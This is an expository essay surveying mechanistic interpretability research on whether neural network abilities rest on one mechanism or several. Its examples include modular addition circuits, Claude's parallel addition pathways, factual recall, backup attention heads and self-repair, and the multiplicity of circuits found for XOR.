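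McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, generalized the relation between frequencies and margins. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a reasonable margin. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random give an average margin above 0.1 at least half the time. They also found that a network can learn to add with a single frequency as its whole basis, but this is rare and happens only at extreme training settings.

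Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, may increase the number of key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, and six of these had between five and nine key frequencies. They suggest that dropout creates a need for redundancy, but this is speculation, and the networks with the most dropout did not have the most frequencies.

### Memorised sums and calculated sums

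Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised their sums but still did badly on the others. Around the 10,000th pass, it abruptly began to get nearly all the unseen sums right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delayed generalisation. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

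To see what happened between these two points, Nanda and colleagues repeated two ablations throughout training. The first removed the five key frequencies from the scores. A memorised solution should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so this ablation should disable the rotations and leave the memorised answers mostly intact. The second kept only a constant and the waves that the rotations produce at those five frequencies, so it should disable the memorised answers and leave the rotations mostly intact. The two ablations correspond to Jones and Smith, who each resisted one of the poisons in the vial.

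Over the first 1,400 passes, the network came to do well on the training sums even without the five frequencies, so memorisation was enough for those sums. The five frequencies on their own achieved almost nothing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the intact network still did well on the training sums, but removing the five frequencies did more and more harm, and keeping only them gave better and better results. In the last stage, up to about pass 14,000, weight decay removed the memorising parts, and performance on unseen sums jumped.

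So in the middle stage, the same weights contained two mechanisms. The ability to add had two bases on the training sums, memorised answers and rotation, but only rotation on the unseen sums, which the network could not have memorised. It is less certain that both mechanisms were sufficient on their own at the same time. One gradually strengthened as the other weakened, so for a while some training sums may have had two sufficient mechanisms, and others two partial ones that were enough only in combination.

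For part of the middle stage, the five frequencies alone did better on the unseen sums than the whole network did. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this to "noise" from the memorised solution. The network already had a basis for solving unseen sums, but another mechanism in the same weights was masking it, much as internal supports can stop a fragile glass from breaking.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, produced a more stable mixture of the two mechanisms. They trained small networks on modular sums after replacing some correct answers with random ones. In one experiment, they trained on half of all possible pairs and gave 35 percent of these a random answer. The network could learn the random answers only by memorising them. Without weight decay or similar measures, it reproduced nearly all the random answers and also got nearly all the unseen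 sums right.

The researchers then measured how periodic each neuron's weights were, since rotation requires periodic weights. The neurons fell into two groups. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network reproduced fewer of the false answers but still did well on unseen sums and on the training sums with correct answers. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, accuracy on unseen sums fell, but the network still reproduced the false answers.

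This is good evidence of two separate mechanisms, but weaker evidence of two bases for one disposition. The periodic neurons were enough for the correctly labelled training sums. The other neurons were enough for the false answers, but they may not have memorised the correct ones as well. On a falsely labelled sum, the two mechanisms favour different answers, and the intact network gives the memorised one. If the training data gave 40 as the answer to 55 + 71, the network would output 40, although it also had a mechanism for getting the correct answer, 13.

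Doshi and colleagues got such networks to give the true answer in two ways. Enough weight decay or dropout almost eliminated the memorising neurons during training. With batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' activations, the network kept the memorising neurons but learned to turn their output down. This masked the memorising basis without removing it.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues described one way of adding on a circle, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that there are at least two. They trained a standard transformer on addition modulo 59, and another with constant attention, meaning that its attention step could only add the lists for the two inputs together. Both placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used the circles differently.

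The standard network seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, and attention can do that multiplication. The constant-attention network seemed to use another method, the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

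On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 4 and 9 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from half past twelve to half past six. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint. This requires taking absolute values, because the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, and ordinary neurons can do that easily.

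The pizza method has a weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The formulas for the scores show the same thing:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03. The pairs that are nearly opposite differ from one frequency to another, so one circle can compensate where another fails.

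Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, though a footnote gives 99.7 percent for the three main circles. One circle was therefore the whole basis for about a third of the sums and at most part of the basis for the rest. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles as several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel.

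Other measurements separated the two networks more directly. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75 percent. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in the constant-attention network, but not in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks changed from one type to the other, with some in between. They suggest that an intermediate network may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. If the two algorithms really are different, that would be plural realisation.

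### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues accept that the details of these networks vary, but argue that all of them follow one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the third must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 leaves those remainders.

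A network does something similar with frequencies. On the circle with frequency 14, the candidates closest to 13 are 5 and 21, then 110 and 29, and so on in steps of eight. A high score at that frequency narrows the answer to this neighbourhood but does not identify it. Another frequency has a different neighbourhood, and the right answer is the only candidate at the centre of both. On this account, the clock and the pizza carry out the same plan in different ways, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their lists of places to visit differently.

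Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the true clock does not arise in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's inputs formed over all pairs of numbers. In both of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the shape was the filled disc characteristic of the pizza. The neurons in the supposed clock network were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which had been a distinguishing mark of the pizza.

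This is strong evidence that the two networks begin their calculations in much the same way. Zhong and colleagues still measured differences in the final scores, which could arise from how the later weights use the disc. Another network, which received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as closely related because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc, though someone else could count them as two mechanisms.

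They also explain why the dispute matters for larger systems. If tiny networks could learn entirely unrelated circuits for one task, a language model might contain many such circuits for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz think language models do rely on different kinds of mechanism in parallel.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, all programs that compute the same function share an algorithm, so every network that adds perfectly uses the same one. At the other, each program is its own algorithm, so no two networks share one. The first standard is too coarse for most purposes. It would equate an efficient method for connecting points at the lowest total cost with a brute-force search through every possibility, since both give the same output, an example from *When are two algorithms the same?*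 (2025). An earlier paper with the same title (2008) expresses doubt that competent computer scientists would always agree about less extreme cases. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) takes an intermediate position, counting many possible circuits as implementations of one algorithm.

We can therefore count one mechanism or several in Zhong's constant-attention network without disagreeing about its weights. Someone interested in the general plan would count one mechanism with three main parts, while someone interested in individual circles would count three copies. If a network had both clock circles and pizza circles, Zhong and colleagues would count two kinds of mechanism, but McCracken and colleagues would count only one.

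The number of parts counted in a network can also depend on the mathematical description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports on a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Standard frequency analysis made it appear to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition. But modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one suitably chosen number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to be adding exponents on a circle. Choosing this description was more than a matter of taste, because it made the network's calculation much simpler to explain.

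Even if the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, a network could still have more than one basis for addition. A bottle that holds two lethal capsules of the same poison is still deadly after one is removed. Likewise, two copies of one algorithm could be two whole bases if each were accurate enough and an experimenter could disable either without harming the other. The circles in Zhong's network mostly fail this test because each gets too many sums wrong, not because they are the same kind of mechanism.

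The contrast between memorising and rotating depends much less on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. The two differ in their results as well as their method, because only rotating gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs outside the training set. They would therefore count as two algorithms even by the coarsest standard, which is based only on inputs and outputs.

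## Adding numbers and recalling facts: several pathways to one answer

Language models can also add, but they are too large for anyone to work out what every part does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an indirect method to trace how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of neurons. Its units, called features, each respond to only a few kinds of input, so a person can often label a feature by reading the text that activates it. To map the model's calculation for a single prompt, the researchers computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The map is imperfect because their best imitation of this model had an error of about 22 percent, so they tested it by suppressing features in Claude itself and checking whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

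### How Claude gets to 95

One pathway estimates the size of the sum from features for the approximate size of each number. These features activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The researchers found a coarser and a finer version of this pathway.

Another pathway finds the final digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Later layers combine the results of the pathways to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

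The features in the middle of each pathway work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs them because it cannot recognise a sum in one step. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and is active if the total is positive. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. Its totals for these two additions would both be positive. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them would have to be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, though neither makes 5.

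Knowing that the final digit is 5 leaves 20 possible sums of two numbers below 100, from 5 to 195. An estimate of 92 then selects 95, which is 3 away, over 85, which is 7 away. This works only if the estimate is within 5 of the right answer, and rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would not be accurate enough:

| Sum | Estimate from rounded numbers | Final digit | Nearest match | Right answer |
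|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 61 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 7 | 97 | 97 |
| 36 + 59 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 5 | 95 or 105 | 95 |
| 34 + 54 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 8 | 78 | 88 |

A sum like 34 + 54 would therefore cause an error in a crude size pathway without affecting the final-digit pathway. Numbers written in base eight would mainly disrupt the final-digit pathway instead. In base eight, 36 + 27 is 65. An ordinary addition table gives 3 as the final digit instead of 5, but an estimate in the low sixties is still nearly right.

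The Anthropic researchers separated the pathways more directly by reversing the sign of individual features. When they did this to the feature for a number ending in 6, the rest of the final-digit pathway weakened, but the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which looks like the correct tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. That explanation may be too simple, because it predicts an answer of 92 when the feature for a number ending in 9 is suppressed instead, and the model answered 91. Suppressing the size features weakened the size pathway and left the final-digit pathway alone.

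Each pathway is therefore only a partial basis for the ability to add. Without the right final digit, the model gives an answer that is close but wrong, and the final digit alone cannot distinguish 95 from 85. Each circle in the modular network would have been enough by itself if the arithmetic had been exact, but a pathway that receives only the last digits could not determine the sum even then.

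As with the two poisons, whether a pathway counts as a whole basis depends on how we describe the manifestation. The final-digit pathway may be a whole basis for giving an answer that ends in the right digit. But someone who asks whether a model can add usually wants to know whether it gets every digit right.

Claude's own explanation does not show how many pathways produced the answer. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

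### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar division of labour in four other models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, and looked for the circuit that produced the models' correct answers.

To test a component, the researchers ran the model on one prompt but replaced that component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifted from 158, the answer to the first prompt, towards 38, the component mattered. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (the units that copy information between positions in the text) brought the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. This circuit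 of heads and neurons accounted for an average of 96 percent of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. They needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of the later layers.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one of the two numbers in the problem, such as whether it is even. Each neuron raises the score of 158 a little or helps later neurons do so. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of rule, counting a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the rule's predictions. They chose the types themselves, so a different list might have divided the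 neurons differently.

They then removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applied started at 95 percent and dropped by 29 percent on average, so the model could often answer correctly without any one type of rule. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

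It is hard to say how many bases this makes. Suppose that seven rules each add one point to the right answer, and five points are enough to beat every wrong answer. Any five rules are then sufficient, with none redundant, so each set of five is a whole basis by the 1982 definition. There are 21 such sets. But any two sets share at least three rules, and removing any three rules makes the model fail. The model is more like a vial with seven milligrams of a poison that kills at five than a vial with 21 poisons. It seems better to call each rule a partial basis and to say that the model has two more rules than it needs.

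The rules can also differ in strength. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

They also examined Pythia at intervals during training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The rules appeared gradually, and removing the relevant ones ruined accuracy at every stage. They found no sign of a separate, earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, whereas the modular network had memorised its training sums before it learned to rotate.

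Other researchers had found that language models use frequencies when they add, as the modular networks do. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but think it describes only part of the mechanism. They also warn that their results may not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. The language models in all these studies, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

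### Michael Jordan's sport

The same Anthropic researchers traced how a model completes the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. One pathway starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another starts from Jordan's name and activates features associated with basketball, which raise basketball's score and lower football's. Suppressing either pathway greatly reduced basketball's score but had less effect on the other pathway, so the two seem to run in parallel.

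Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found the same arrangement for other facts, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Their prompts had a subject, such as the Colosseum, and a relation, such as being in a certain country. Because a transformer adds up its components' outputs, they could estimate how much each component contributed directly to the score of each word, and whether an attention head drew that contribution from the subject or the relation. They distinguished four mechanisms:

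- Subject heads draw on the subject and raise words associated with it. For the Colosseum, these include "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads draw on the relation and raise many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- The layers of neurons at the end of the prompt raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

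The network answers "Italy" because both pathways support it. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises multiples of 6. It could give a number one point for being divisible by 2 and another for being divisible by 3, and accept totals above 1.5. The number 12 would score two points and pass, while 8 and 9 would each score one and fail. Neither test is enough alone, but together they let the network recognise multiples of 6 without memorising them.

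They suggest that adding up several simple contributions may be easier for models than doing one long calculation. Some support for wrong answers does little harm, because small differences in score become large differences in probability. If "Italy" scores 5 points higher than "Spain", for instance, it is about 148 times as probable.

Some ordinary prompts also separate the information supplied by the subject from that supplied by the relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The relation was enough to produce a sport, but the model had no stored fact about the person with which to select the right one. Conversely, when Pythia is given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score for "basketball", which is linked to Jordan but is not a country.

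The relation pathway is clearly a partial basis of factual recall. The subject pathway is harder to classify. If the disposition's only trigger is the question about Jordan's sport, a mechanism that made "basketball" more likely whenever his name appeared might be enough. But that mechanism could not answer other questions about Jordan, so the subject pathway is also only a partial basis of the more general disposition to answer questions about him.

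Chughtai and colleagues say that most, though not all, of the individual mechanisms cannot do the task alone. Mixed heads seem the best candidates for a whole basis because they use both kinds of information, but any one of them may be too weak. The evidence on relation heads comes mostly from one fairly small model, and preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

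The researchers call recall additive only if its contributing components differ in kind. Two identical heads that each raised the score for "basketball" would not qualify, though either might be a whole basis for the disposition by itself if it were strong enough. Additive recall therefore differs from plural realisation, and finding one is not evidence of the other.

### A motley mix

Beckmann and Queloz see a language model as a motley mix of mechanisms, from recitation of memorised text and crude rules of thumb to circuits that carry out a general procedure. In their view, a model that has learned a sophisticated method may still use cruder ones alongside it. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than how sophisticated language models are in general.

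One example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its activations contain a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation so that a disc changed colour, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely on the representation less. The researchers who noticed this suggested that it uses simpler rules instead once few squares are empty.

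If they are right, the model's ability to find legal moves has different bases at different stages of the game. This case would be closer to the vial than addition is, because the board representation would produce the move in some positions and the simpler rules in others. But the change of mechanism is still a hypothesis. Nikankin and colleagues say other work has found that this model relies on many heuristics anyway, so the contrast between the stages may be less sharp than it looks.

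Evidence for a mixture also comes from the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those that support more widely shared skills. They used the curvature of the loss, which is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply.

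Each memorised passage is very sensitive to a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Suppose 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects no other passage. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of just 1 for every passage has an average of 1. So over a large body of text, average curvature should be high along the directions for shared skills and close to zero along those for recitation.

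Merullo and colleagues applied this idea to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They divided each table of weights *W* in its neuron layers into components, each of which reads one direction *vⱼ* from the input and writes one direction *uᵢ* to the output. The estimated curvature of a component is

λᵢμⱼ,

where μⱼ is the average squared activation along *vⱼ*, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along *uᵢ*. A component therefore scores highly if ordinary text often uses it and the predictions are sensitive to what it writes.

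The researchers then compared ordinary text with passages the model had memorised, meaning it could continue them word for word. In one of the later layers, the input directions in the lowest half of the ranking were 23 percent more active on memorised text, while those in the top tenth were 26 percent more active on ordinary text. The researchers saw a similar pattern in image classifiers that had to memorise random labels for a tenth of their training pictures.

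Next, they set the low-curvature components to zero. The edited language model reproduced much less memorised text. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it remained good at logical reasoning and at answering factual questions when the prompt supplied the relevant information. Performance fell most on the tasks that had activated the deleted components most strongly.

This supports the view that one model uses different kinds of mechanism for different tasks. It also fits the finding that arithmetic depends on many narrow rules, since a general addition procedure would presumably use the same weights for every sum and so have higher average curvature. But it is not direct evidence that any one ability has two complete bases, because each ability could have a single basis that differs from the others.

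Deleting the high-curvature components instead would not be very informative either. By definition, removing them does the most damage across ordinary text, so recitation might stop only because the model could no longer produce sensible text.

### Parts of one mechanism

A critic of the motley-mix view could say that pathways which always combine are parts of one mechanism. The size and final-digit pathways both contribute to the answer, but neither can find it alone. The critic would count them and the later layers that combine them as one mechanism for addition because together they carry out a single computation, just as a lighter's fuel supply and flint are parts of one mechanism for making a flame.

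A defender of the mixture could point out that the final-digit pathway also works without the pathway that usually accompanies it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in certain academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Other features supplied the journal's approximate founding date, and the addition feature helped supply the final 5. When the Anthropic researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

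This is a good reason to treat the addition table as a mechanism in its own right. But it doesn't make the table a complete basis for adding 36 and 59, just as fitting a second lighter doesn't make a flint sufficient for a flame. The critic and the defender can both be right if one is counting the bases of a particular ability and the other is counting reusable parts of the network.

The test from the vial still applies to the ability itself. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the feature for either final digit in 36 + 59, the model no longer gave the right answer, which supports the critic. For Othello-GPT, researchers would need to disable the board representation in one run and the simpler rules in another, using the same positions. If the model found legal moves both times, that would count against the critic.

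Factual questions may offer a more promising case. Suppose a prompt contains a short biography of Jordan, followed by a question about which sport he played. The model might read the answer in the biography or recall it from its weights. Recall can be enough, because models often answer such questions without a biography. The edit by Merullo and colleagues suggests that reading can be enough too, since the model still answered well from supplied information after the edit weakened its recall.

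However, these results come from different prompts, and the edit may have left enough recall to help with the reading. A better experiment would use the same biography and question in every run. Researchers would stop attention heads from copying from the biography in one run, and suppress what the model recalls about Jordan in another. If the model answered "basketball" both times but failed when they did both at once, reading and recall would each be a complete basis for that answer. The two might still share the features that raise the scores of all sports.

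## Two ways of miscounting mechanisms: backup components and rival circuits

Researchers usually count the mechanisms behind a behaviour by ablating a component to see whether the behaviour survives, or by searching for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Both methods can give the wrong number. Ablating one mechanism may cause another to take over, so that neither looks necessary, and a search may return many circuits that are pieces or descriptions of a single mechanism. An experiment on whether a model reads Jordan's sport from the prompt or recalls it would have to avoid both errors.

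### Mary, John and the backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across many such sentences generated from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average lead was 3.56 points, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

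A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. The model's attention heads do something similar:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred and pass on its earlier position.
2. Other heads use this information to turn later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the end of the sentence, which raises its score.

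The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. To their surprise, the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent. Heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name.

Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four behaved much like the regular name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The model also has two heads that lower the score of the right name. After the ablation they lowered it less, and one even began to raise it, so part of the recovery came from this change.

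Someone relying on this ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Ablating only the backup heads would probably also do little harm, since they contribute little while the name movers are working. Testing each group separately could therefore suggest that neither is a basis for the task, when either can do most of it.

Checking how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour doesn't solve this problem. The researchers' full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, came within 0.46 points of the whole model's lead. A smaller circuit without the backups or the opposing heads came closer, within 0.1 points.

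They therefore proposed a test of completeness. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough. An explanation that mentions only the first circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But if we delete that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. In general, let F be the average lead of the right name, C the proposed circuit and M the whole model. For every set K of parts of C, the difference

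|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst choice of K, however, the difference reached 3.09 points, or 87 percent of the model's original lead. So even this circuit leaves out something that can do much of the work.

The second poison in Paterson's vial can act alongside the first, but the backup heads are more like an emergency generator, which contributes nothing to the lighting until the power fails. The 1982 definition requires a basis to be causally operative, so on these sentences the backups are at most a potential second basis.

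*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports, though, that some of the backup heads do copy names in the unaltered model on other text. Backup heads also began copying when the researchers gave them the activations that the regular name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. They also mention that some heads with very basic jobs don't seem to have replacements. If their explanation is right, the model's general disposition to copy names has several operative bases, even if only one group of heads does most of the copying in the sentences about Mary and John.

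### Recovery without a second mechanism

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the backup heads. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer of attention heads at a time and measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer.

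In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

That 70 percent figure can arise even when no second mechanism supplies the answer. Suppose one component adds 1 point to the right answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If we ablate the first component, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. Other components seem to have repaired 70 percent of the damage, but none of them has supplied the answer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of the model's 32 layers, almost all of the compensation was of this kind.

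Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads instead of whole layers, in several families of models and on general text. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the final score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 points and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

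Some of this recovery is simply rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its activations by a number *S* that reflects their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. If *D* is the head's direct contribution and the ablation removes all of it, the change in the score is

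(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score − (*S*/*S*′) × *D*.

Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other head or neuron behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of the loss of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy.

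Suppression and correction also occur in models that nobody has ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the activations. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite in direction. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore weaken the correction that follows it, which could look like self-repair. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup name movers.

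A true second basis has to supply the answer itself. Researchers could look for one by ablating the first mechanism while holding the scale and the opposing components at the values they had in the intact run. Any remaining recovery would have to come from components that had started to support the right answer. Rushing and Nanda recommend one part of this procedure, freezing the rescaling step during an ablation.

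### Finding parallel paths

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why a standard search can overlook a second path, and distinguishes three ways two components can combine. In an AND gate both are necessary, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER gate each adds to the total. These correspond roughly to two partial bases, two whole bases and the additive recall of facts.

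One type of search starts from a normal run and disrupts one connection at a time. This finds AND gates, because disrupting either input stops the behaviour. At an OR gate, disrupting one input changes nothing, so methods that estimate each connection's effect separately miss both inputs. Methods that delete connections one after another do slightly better. Deleting the first path makes the second necessary, so they keep the second and find one path instead of two.

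Another search starts from a disrupted run and restores connections. At an OR gate, restoring either path brings the behaviour back, so this search finds both. But it has trouble with AND gates, since restoring one input has no effect without the other. Researchers can recover both kinds of gate by combining the two searches.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a different method, designed for backup components. It removes a set of components that researchers have already identified and tests which others then become important. This is a good way to find backups, but it doesn't show whether they are ever active in the intact network.

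### Duplicate parts and different parts

Biologists distinguish two ways an organism can have several parts for one job. Redundancy means having duplicates of the same part. Jellyfish, an example from the review article *Degeneracy*, have many pacemaker units that each generate the swimming rhythm. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for instance, different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid.

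This use of "redundancy" differs from the one in the 1982 definition of a basis, where a redundant part is one that the basis does not need.

*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars. Contaminated fuel would stop both engines, but a lack of wind would stop only the sails. Two different mechanisms are therefore more likely than two duplicates to have different masks, so they are easier to tell apart by masking.

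The four backup heads that behave like regular name movers are nearly duplicates, while those that copy both names are a better example of degeneracy. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They think parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers examine only a narrow sample of the model's training text. The heads' jobs may then overlap on sentences about Mary and John but differ elsewhere. According to *Degeneracy*, such partial overlap is typical of degenerate parts in biology.

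### Eighty-five circuits for one small function

A search for circuits can also produce far too many candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

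They first ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. A labelling passed if every neuron's activations matched its gate on all the inputs.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. One algorithm for XOR is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. If a neuron seems to store the value of A AND B, the researchers run the network on the inputs 0 and 1 but replace that neuron's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 1. According to the algorithm, the output should change from 1 to 0. The match is perfect if the network's output agrees with the algorithm for every such swap.

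If each test had a unique result, one circuit with one interpretation would have passed, as would one algorithm in one place. The researchers found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

| What was not unique | Result in the main example |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits computed XOR without error |
| The interpretation of a circuit | about 536 per circuit on average |
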